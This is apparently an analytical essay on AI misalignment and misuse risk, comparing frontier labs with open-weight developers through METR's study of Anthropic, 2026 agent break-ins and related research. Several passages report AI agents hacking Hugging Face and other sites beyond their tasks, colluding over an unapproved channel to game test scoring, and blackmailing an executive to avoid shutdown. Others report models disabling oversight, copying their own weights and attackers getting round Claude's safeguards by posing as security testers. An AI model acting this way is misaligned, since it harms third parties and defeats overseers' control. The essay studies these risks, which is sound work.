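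Internal users may also work without the safeguards that a company applies to its customers. The Next Web reports that in May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters to block help with biological weapons, but that until April 2026 it did not run the filters on contractors' conversations with its models, a total of 133 million conversations. The lapse mattered more for misuse than for misalignment, but it is a concrete case of a safeguard that did not cover people working for the company.

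After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, a small newsletter offered a rule of thumb for combining these factors. In EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), risk is proportional to

(reasoning × tools × authority × connectivity × persistence × scale) ÷ (containment × monitoring × policy enforcement)

The formula came from a quick chat with one of OpenAI's models, and nobody has measured any of its terms. Multiplying them is still sensible, because even a very capable model can do little without tools or a network connection. If two organisations run the same model, but one runs ten times as many copies and gives the model ten times the authority, the formula makes that organisation's risk a hundred times greater. Internal use at a frontier developer scores high on nearly every term in the numerator. The developer can also afford to score high on the terms in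 the denominator, which reduce the risk, while a small company using another developer's model often cannot.

When a model helps build its successor, it can pass on its faults, even if it isn't scheming. For example, a model that has learned to exploit weak tests might write weak tests for the next one. If each generation also shortens the time it takes to build another, people have less time to find what is wrong with one model before a stronger one arrives. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human involvement.

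Anthropic has not reached that limit, but AI already does a lot of its work. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. His inference holds only if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

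Outsiders could once follow AI progress fairly well by testing released models, but they now miss much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that observers and policymakers struggle to judge the pace because most research happens within frontier laboratories. Outside evaluators mostly gain access by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. A bill before the American Congress would require developers to report on risks from internal use, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*; "What rules for frontier developers alone reach and miss" discusses such duties.

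Secrecy raises the possible harm because the people best placed to warn others also have commercial reasons to carry on. It also lets a company publish a more reassuring account than the one it gives in private. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

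In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the February edition of the Risk Report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It disagrees about speed, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

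### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its much longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. It examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration comes from AI. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and data on how employees used AI, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests for data. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

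The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described above. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would mean that almost nothing had changed. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of the apparent acceleration is a correction, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR weighed all this with evidence it could not publish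 and settled on about twice the old rate, though not everyone on the team agreed. It said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. METR had data on three, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October. Anthropic's technical documentation for a small model, Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. According to thezvi, the public models alone could still be read as showing steady progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared, but he thinks that reading fails once the internal models are added.

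METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, but stresses how uncertain this is and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If this means 80 per cent of the extra speed, a company moving at twice its old rate would move at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. At the 1.4-fold estimate, the figure would be about 1.1. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor. An engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

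The index may also overstate progress, because it favours tasks that a program or another model can grade, and progress on these may be faster than on messy work. Chan and Huamani report the same caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But METR says that the index has sometimes understated real-world gains, and that automating more research tasks could raise the pace again. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in that finding. Staff told METR that, for now, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

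Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. If he is right that the details would help others, publishing them would help other developers acquire the same dangerous capabilities, but withholding them leaves a few companies to judge their own risks.

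### What a faster leader does to the gap

The effect on followers depends on whether they speed up too. Suppose a follower is *k* months behind a leader and both improve at the same steady rate. The leader then doubles its rate and the follower does not. For the first *k* months the lag stays the same, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at the old speed. After *T* months, where *T* is greater than *k*, the follower has gone *T* − *k* months' worth of old progress beyond the point where the leader sped up. The leader covered that distance in half the time, so the lag has become

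*T* − (*T* − *k*)/2 = (*T* + *k*)/2

If the lag starts at six months, it would be nine months a year after the change and fifteen months after two years. The gap in performance grows faster, tripling in the first year from six months' worth of progress at the old rate to eighteen.

If all this had happened when the acceleration METR measured began, in October 2025, open-weight developers' lag in months should be growing by now. Most evaluators report lags of roughly four to seven months, with no clear sign of growth, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes the gap as narrowing. Followers may also have accelerated, using their own coding agents or the leaders' released models. The gain may be mostly in models that Anthropic has not released, which outside comparisons do not include. Or it may be smaller than METR thinks. METR studied one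 company and did not measure followers, so its study does not distinguish between these explanations.

A wider gap between leading and trailing developers would help contain the trailing developers' models only if the capability level at which developers lose control of a model rises as the frontier advances. If that level is fixed, faster progress mainly gives the leaders less time to prepare before they reach it.

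### The incidents of 2026

Fears about internal agents used to rest mainly on laboratory experiments and theory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

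OpenAI was the company best able to stop the agents, but it did not know what they had done until about a week after the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible to 20 July.

The table sets this incident beside others from the same year that earlier sections have introduced.

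| Company | Operator or setting | System and task | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own test of hacking skills | About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | A security test on machines left online by mistake | Claude models looking for hidden data on a fictional network | Entry into the systems of three real organisations |
| OpenAI | A research task | An agent looking into public health spending | Break-in at an Australian government website |
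| Meta | A Meta employee's own inbox | An agent that was supposed to suggest changes and wait | Loss of hundreds of messages |

The table includes Meta because the person running the agent worked there, and the other companies because they trained the models. The Meta case is therefore about a user who gave an agent access to something she cared about, and isn't evidence about Meta as a developer.

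The table also lists only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Leading developers keep detailed logs, attract reporters and sometimes invite METR in. Anthropic has disclosed much that it did not have to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August Risk Report, thezvi writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would reveal them all, assuming it has not left out the worst. A small company whose agent got into a stranger's server might never find out, and would have little reason to announce it if it did.

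This bias could be large. Suppose half of all incidents at leading developers become public, but only one in fifty elsewhere. If 30 incidents had happened elsewhere, far more than the table lists, the chance that none became public would be 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent. These rates are invented, but a list of known cases can't show that misalignment happens mostly at the frontier. The section "Misalignment risk outside the leading laboratories" covers the evidence on careless operators of open models.

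The cases do support the narrower claim that strong models combined with broad access and poor isolation cause unintended harm. Some organisations other than developers also have that combination. METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others for years, and government bodies such as AISI run advanced models through simulated attacks. An evaluator that left a test machine online could cause the same kind of accident as the one in Anthropic's tests, even if it had never trained a model. The risk therefore comes from access as well as development. A developer that keeps its model closed can set conditions on an evaluator's access, so the same few companies still bear some of the responsibility.

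### Bad engineering or misalignment?

Some sceptics think the incidents are weak evidence of misaligned AI. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers attribute the Hugging Face attack to how OpenAI trained and tested the agents. The writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmental alarm and claim no expertise in AI. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, which taught the agents to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, and switched off safeguards that its commercial products use. The writers compare such incidents to test flights, which push a prototype until something breaks. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

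The essay's account of the attack is plausible and fits METR's finding about the scoring, but it also describes how misalignment arises. An agent that breaks into a company because training rewarded cheating does something neither its developer nor its user intended, and it doesn't need anything like a will of its own to do so. The essay calls the concept of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that follows an order to design a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website nobody told it to hack. Separating misuse from misalignment removes that problem, since the bioweapon is misuse. The comparison with test flights is also less comforting than the writers intend, because test pilots try to keep their prototypes away from towns and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

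The sceptics have a stronger case about the remedy. If weak isolation let the agents out, better isolation would stop many such accidents, and a developer can fix its test machines long before anyone solves alignment. The incidents are also poor evidence that a system could defeat a determined effort to shut it down, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not making such an effort when the break-ins happened. But if the sceptics' explanation is correct, the risk is still concentrated inside AI developers, because most agents with their safeguards off, huge budgets and no outside supervision are there.

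### Whether open-weight models can wait

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) was posted on 24 November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. It draws on the concentration of advanced research to argue that recursive self-improvement is the most urgent danger and that governments should stop frontier development, which does not require banning open-weight models. The author discloses a job at a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a direct interest in their not being banned, although a stop to frontier development would bind other companies.

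According to danielms, current open-weight models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work for long enough to start improving themselves. Developers behind the frontier could not use them for this anyway, danielms adds, because AI research takes an enormous amount of computing power. Someone who downloads a model gets its capability but not the thousands of chips its developer uses for experiments. So even if self-improvement requires a fixed level of capability, publishing the weights of a model that reaches it would not enable everyone to carry out the whole process.

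danielms also says that the gap between internal frontier models and open ones is probably widening, and cites METR's study of Anthropic. The study gives some reason to expect this but doesn't measure it, for the reasons above.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reaches a similar view with a different argument. It estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and expects the lead to last. If closed models are aligned and open ones are dangerous, it argues, the closed models will have had six months to warn people and help them prepare, and defenders will keep an advantage afterwards. But it also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. Until somebody does, the leading companies can't build an aligned model to help defenders, and their lead mainly means that they will face the alignment problem first.

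Both arguments are strongest against the scenario in which a hobbyist's downloaded model takes over the world. They are weaker when applied to a company like Moonshot, which trains its own models and has chips to experiment with. Such a company can start automating its research once its own models are good enough, even if the leaders never leak or give it anything. Most estimates put its models months behind the leaders' models.

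## Misalignment risk outside the leading laboratories

Moonshot trains its own models, but many more organisations build agents on weights that companies like Moonshot have published. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, argues that loss of control among these developers and users is at least as serious a risk as loss of control inside a leading laboratory. The argument is more about precautions than capability. Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs a system wants to stay in control of it and will take basic steps to do so, but somebody who downloads a model may take none of those steps.

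The post describes conversations in August 2024 at Constellation, a research centre, where most of the researchers worried much less about open models than about the laboratories' closed ones. It calls their view "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". They expected closed models to stay ahead, so any danger would appear first inside a laboratory, and there would be time to act before open models caught up. Developers would then stop publishing weights, or governments would make them stop.

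This view can be right even if misalignment becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, provided people use the lag well. The post gives four reasons to doubt that they will. Laboratories may not report warning signs, nobody has agreed what counts as one, other developers may keep publishing anyway, and governments have not committed to stopping them. Either of the first two problems could be enough to waste the lag. The last two would have to happen together, because either voluntary restraint or a law would be enough to stop publication. If each of the four had an independent 70 per cent chance of going well, the chance of using the lag well would be about 45 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3)).

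### Whether laboratories report warning signs, and who recognises them

When the post appeared, Anthropic's safety policy promised to publish test summaries only for models it had deployed, which the post described as probably the strongest promise in the industry. Laboratories have since disclosed more than this would suggest. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered an unreleased model, and the company made its models' break-ins public. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its pilot assessment of four leading companies concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The post had raised the concern that laboratories would keep such findings to themselves.

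But the companies chose to give METR access, and others share much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from a group that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, grades nine companies from B+ to D- on information sharing. New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours, but only from January 2027, according to Failure First's *Active Research*. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

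Astral Codex Ten argues that a superintelligent system planning a takeover would avoid alerting anyone until it was ready to succeed. If so, the laboratories' head start would produce plenty of warnings about systems that conceal their plans badly, but few about the most dangerous ones.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as a serious warning sign. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) called the Hugging Face attack a loss-of-control incident, while the Breakthrough Journal essay blamed bad engineering. The attack was not loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, because OpenAI could still stop its agents. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) discussed the problem under the heading "indications and warning", an intelligence term for signs that an attack is coming. Five months later, the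 Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and all of them got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

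### Whether others stop publishing

Voluntary restraint fails if even one developer keeps publishing powerful open models. According to the 2025 post, public access to one such model creates roughly the same risk as public access to every model of that class, and Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba would probably keep publishing. The post also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that open models should be safer against unintended harm because more people can inspect them.

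The summer of 2026 partly tested how Chinese developers respond to fears about their models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, too soon to have reacted to it, but followed it with the stronger K3.1 Pro in November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The developers did respond, mainly by limiting misuse, but they kept publishing models.

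American companies mostly supported open weights. Astral Codex Ten reports that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, endorsed them in a public letter. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models that lack dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped even their pledges to pause on their own if they approached their danger limits. Some of them made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

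No government has committed to banning open models once they show signs of escaping control. Astral Codex Ten says that parts of the Trump administration lean against open weights but have not asked for a full ban. International enforcement looks even further off. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Michael Kratsios told a meeting of the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Chinese experts have been more receptive to the idea. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's internet regulator, that proposes cross-border early warning and emergency procedures for halting the deployment of models. When China introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, Concordia AI judged that they were "not the end of open weight".

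Laws are also slow compared with the lag between leading and open models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect more than a year later. With a lag of four to eight months, open models would by then have matched everything the leading models could do when the act was signed. The act only requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which is far less controversial than banning the publication of weights.

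Laboratories have been more forthcoming than the post predicted, but its other three doubts have mostly proved justified. How much this matters depends on whether open models are likely to misbehave and whether they could do catastrophic harm if they did.

### How easily a model becomes misaligned

Models behind the frontier can also be prone to misbehave. The 2025 post cites an experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which began with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original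 GPT-4o gave none.

The effect depended on the context of the requests as well as the insecure code. When the users in the training examples said they needed the code for a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the effect more weakly, at around 5 per cent.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced much higher rates in open models when they replaced the insecure code with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. But larger models may be more susceptible. In the version of the original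 study that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, also found that larger models were more vulnerable to harmful examples hidden in their training data.

A well-meaning company could therefore accidentally make a model misaligned by tuning it on poor data. This can happen to closed models too, since Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. However, OpenAI can inspect the data its customers upload and withdraw the resulting model.

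Other experiments tested what models do as agents. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account. The agent learned from the messages that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. An earlier study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), found deceptive behaviour in four closed models and in Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B. Some models tried to disable their oversight or copy what they took to be their own weights to another server.

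The blackmail scenario was contrived, because the researchers left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models may have detected this. In a variant of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where its output described the situation as real, and in under 7 per cent of runs where its output described it as a test. The blackmail rates therefore poorly predict how often the same models would blackmail a real employer. The comparison between developers is more informative, because all the models faced the same scenario. On that evidence, an open model was about as prone to misbehave as the leading laboratories' closed ones.

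None of these experiments measured whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A model small enough to run on a laptop has no means of enslaving humanity, even if it recommends doing so. In 2023 an anonymous developer built an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. This was attempted misuse, but the agent did no serious damage because it lacked the ability, and a misaligned agent would have failed for the same reason. Capability tests measure what a model can do when instructed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's testing body, says that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent in late 2023. A loss-of-control catastrophe requires both this kind of ability and a harmful tendency in the same system, and harmful tendencies are already common.

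### Comparing developers

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tries to measure capability and safety together. Its first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform uses benchmarks to give every model a capability score and a safety score for each kind of danger. It then combines the two scores into a risk index that rises with capability and falls with safety. The index therefore rises when a model's capability grows faster than its safeguards improve.

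In the year to that edition, the highest loss-of-control index of any model rose by 50 per cent, and the highest cyberattack index rose by 31 per cent. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices even though they were among the most capable, while the loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok rose sharply. Open and closed models were broadly similar in safety. These results give some support to the idea that certain leading developers are more careful than their rivals. They do not show that carelessness is particular to trailing or open-weight developers, since Grok came from a rich American company whose models were close to the frontier.

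The 2026 editions were less reassuring. Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it said the risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. But it had launched a second version of the platform in July, so some of that increase may come from changes in measurement.

An index like this has serious limits as a guide to loss of control. It relies on indirect measures, such as whether a model lies under pressure. On the first edition's honesty benchmark, only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Dishonesty might be an early sign of a model that works against its developer, but it could also be an ordinary fault. The index also combines capability and safety, so a strong model with good safeguards can get the same score as a weak one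 with none, even though the two call for different responses.

The scores also describe models as their developers released them. Users may remove an open model's safety training soon after downloading it, and a company may run its own closed model internally with safeguards off, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The GPT family's low index did not predict that incident because the index does not cover how well a company isolates and monitors its machines.

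Many safety comparisons also mix misuse with misalignment. The 2025 post cites a test by researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which DeepSeek-R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. That is strong evidence of weak safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't show that the model is misaligned, because a model that obeys every request might also stop whenever it is told to.

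The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models, so it can consider their plans and policies. On existential safety, meaning preparation for dangers that could end or permanently cripple humanity, no company scored above C-, and most got D or lower. The institute's reviewers have demanding standards, but a leading company can be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough.

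### A careless follower and a careful leader

Suppose that misalignment becomes catastrophic at a fixed level of capability. A careful leader reaches it first, and from then on has a small, constant chance each month of causing a catastrophe. A careless follower reaches it *k* months later, and its monthly chance is *r* times as high. While the chances are small, each developer's total risk is roughly its monthly chance multiplied by the number of months it has been past the threshold. The follower's total therefore overtakes the leader's after

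*T* = *kr* ÷ (*r* − 1)

months, counting from the day the leader crossed. With a lag of six months, a follower that is twice as dangerous overtakes the leader after a year, and one that is ten times as dangerous does so after less than seven months. Several followers count together, so ten that are each exactly as careful as the leader have the same effect as one that is ten times as dangerous.

On these assumptions, the leader is the main concern for only a few months, after which the careless follower becomes the main concern. The calculation leaves out some good reasons to worry more about the leader. The leader runs far more copies of its models and gives them more access. Its models also keep improving after they cross the threshold, which could raise its monthly chance of causing a catastrophe. And if a catastrophe is permanent, the first few months matter a great deal, because there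 may be no later period in which the follower poses the greater risk.

A careless follower can also become more careful. If a leader solves a safety problem and publishes the solution, the follower can adopt it for much less than it cost to discover. Concordia AI has written about DeepSeek's work to stop its agents from exploiting flaws in how their training scores them, and about a new safety department at ByteDance. But a follower that publishes its models' weights, as DeepSeek does, can't make other people monitor the agents they run, however carefully it trained them.

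### Stronger systems as a defence

The main reply in the comments on the 2025 post came from a researcher who works on ways to control AI. He argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled their models, even while others build misaligned ones. In his view, the stronger systems can defend against attacks by the weaker ones and outcompete them for resources and in research.

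Competition matters because an escaped model needs computing power to run, and, as another commenter pointed out, published weights don't come with any. A rogue system would have to earn, steal or borrow that power while better systems were doing most of the profitable work. The same commenter noted an exception for harms that take very little computation, such as giving someone clear instructions for a weapon.

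If the reply is right, the threshold for misalignment moves. But the reply holds only if defenders act in time. If a rogue system started on one server and doubled its hardware every month, defenders would face four servers after two months and about a thousand after ten. The monthly rate is made up, but with any steady doubling, the system grows exponentially while defenders wait.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 sequel to the 2025 post, quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought that a minor laboratory might, in 2028, publish a model as capable as the best of early 2027. By then, he argued, an "army of superintelligences" would probably detect a terrorist group using the model to build a biological weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if detection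 failed. He said he was not confident of this. The sequel objects that this defence would come too late, because models are already beginning to help with biological weapons and the superintelligences do not yet exist.

The defence also has to be feasible. The sequel argues that stopping every dangerous use of open models would take something close to worldwide surveillance backed by military force, which no country could impose alone. It notes that Amodei, whose company would presumably supply some of the defending systems, warns strongly against mass surveillance with AI. Milder measures would probably achieve more than the sequel suggests. Defenders can repair software and ask cloud companies to watch for suspicious customers without monitoring everyone who owns a computer. But these measures would miss a system running quietly on private hardware. "Policies for capabilities that are already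 widely available" covers them and who should get early access to strong models.

Finally, the leaders' own systems have to be trustworthy. This is far from certain today, because METR found it plausible that agents inside the leading companies had a motive to run without human knowledge. The commenter allows for "controlled" as well as aligned models, since a developer could get useful work from a system it did not trust by restricting and checking it. That makes the condition easier to meet, but the restrictions could hinder the defence. A system that hunts for rogue agents across many networks needs speed and broad permissions, which a cautious developer would withhold from a system it did not trust.

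### Where the threshold stops moving

One commenter on the 2025 post proposed setting the limit for open models at full autonomous replication and adaptation. A system with this ability can copy itself to new machines, pay for them and adjust when people try to stop it, without human help. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how easy it is to rent a server or break into a neglected one. Better models elsewhere make this harder only if somebody uses them to secure the machines, so the threshold for replication is close to fixed.

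Replication alone need not be catastrophic. Computer worms have copied themselves across the internet for decades, and people have cleaned up after them. The commenter hoped, and thought, that there was a large enough gap between the ability to replicate and the ability to take over. That gap no longer protects people once a self-sustaining system can also do something that stronger systems cannot undo, such as arranging the release of a new pathogen. From that point misalignment is a fixed-threshold danger, meaning that any system above a certain level of capability can pose it, even if stronger systems exist.

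Nobody has shown that an open model is near that point. METR studied the leading laboratories' internal agents in February and March 2026. If open models trail those agents by the usual two to eight months, they could start a minimal rogue deployment by late 2026. But the agents METR studied already had a company's hardware and permissions, which a downloaded model lacks.

Testing a model before publication may not settle whether it is below the threshold, because its abilities can grow afterwards. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Another commenter noted that by February 2025 anyone could cheaply train it to reason at length before answering, using a thousand worked examples, which had not been possible when Meta released it. The commenter concluded that governments should judge open models by the computation used to train them and by how well they predict text, since nobody can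 list everything a later technique might draw out. Somebody replied that it was already too late to apply such a rule to Llama 3. A developer that relies on tests instead has to leave a margin for techniques that do not exist yet, and it has no good way to know how large.

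## Misuse by individuals and small groups

People can draw new abilities out of a published model, and they can also alter it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. If premise 3 is right that catastrophic misuse requires only a fixed level of capability, more people become able to commit it as that capability spreads. But attackers also need skill, materials, money and time, and a biological weapon takes far more of these than most cyberattacks do.

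### How many attackers a model adds

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with some stated alternative, such as searching the internet. Even a large uplift may add few attackers. Suppose that *N* people want to carry out some kind of attack, and that a share *m* of them have the materials, money and time for it. A model raises the share with enough skill from *s*₀ to *s*₁. If skill and means are unrelated, the number of people who become able to attack is

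*N* × *m* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

In an invented example, 10,000 people want to carry out an attack, and a model raises the share with enough skill from 1 to 10 per cent. This tenfold increase adds 900 attackers if all 10,000 have everything else they need, but about one if only one in a thousand does.

Most cyberattacks are closer to the first case, because the only equipment they need is a computer and an internet connection, while biological weapons are closer to the second. Skill and means also tend to go together in biology, since most people with access to a suitable laboratory already know how to work in it. A model that replaces basic skill may therefore add even fewer attackers than the formula gives. But one person who started a pandemic could do more harm than 900 extortionists, so a small number of added attackers can still be a large risk.

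### Cyberattacks with less skill

Someone who wants to steal a company's data needs a way into its network, such as a stolen password, and then the skill and time to find what is valuable. Skill and labour used to be the main limits, and an AI model can supply some of both. The low cost of AISI's simulated attack suggests that money is rarely the obstacle.

One of the first large examples was a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes that the group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing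 as a security company testing defences.

Within a year, much smaller operators were using GTG-1002's method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company found the method among every class of attacker it investigated, and it notes that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it.

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, on at least four sites. A separate break-in yielded about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The month-long campaign ran on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist paid nothing for the computing. In another case, suspected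 affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

Some of the attackers were not beginners. Two members of a Chinese group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

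The cases are good evidence that individuals and small groups can now attack many victims at once, but weaker evidence of how much the models helped. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It had no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI, and it selected its most notable cases.

None of these attacks was a catastrophe. The attackers stole data, demanded money and spied on people. The nearest thing to a physical danger was one group's claim that it could control the current in home electric-car chargers. Shutting down a country's power supply for weeks would take many more steps, with people trying to stop the attack, and open-weight models are still poor at long attacks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a set of long attack scenarios.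 The model often finished its reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in but failed to complete the remaining steps.

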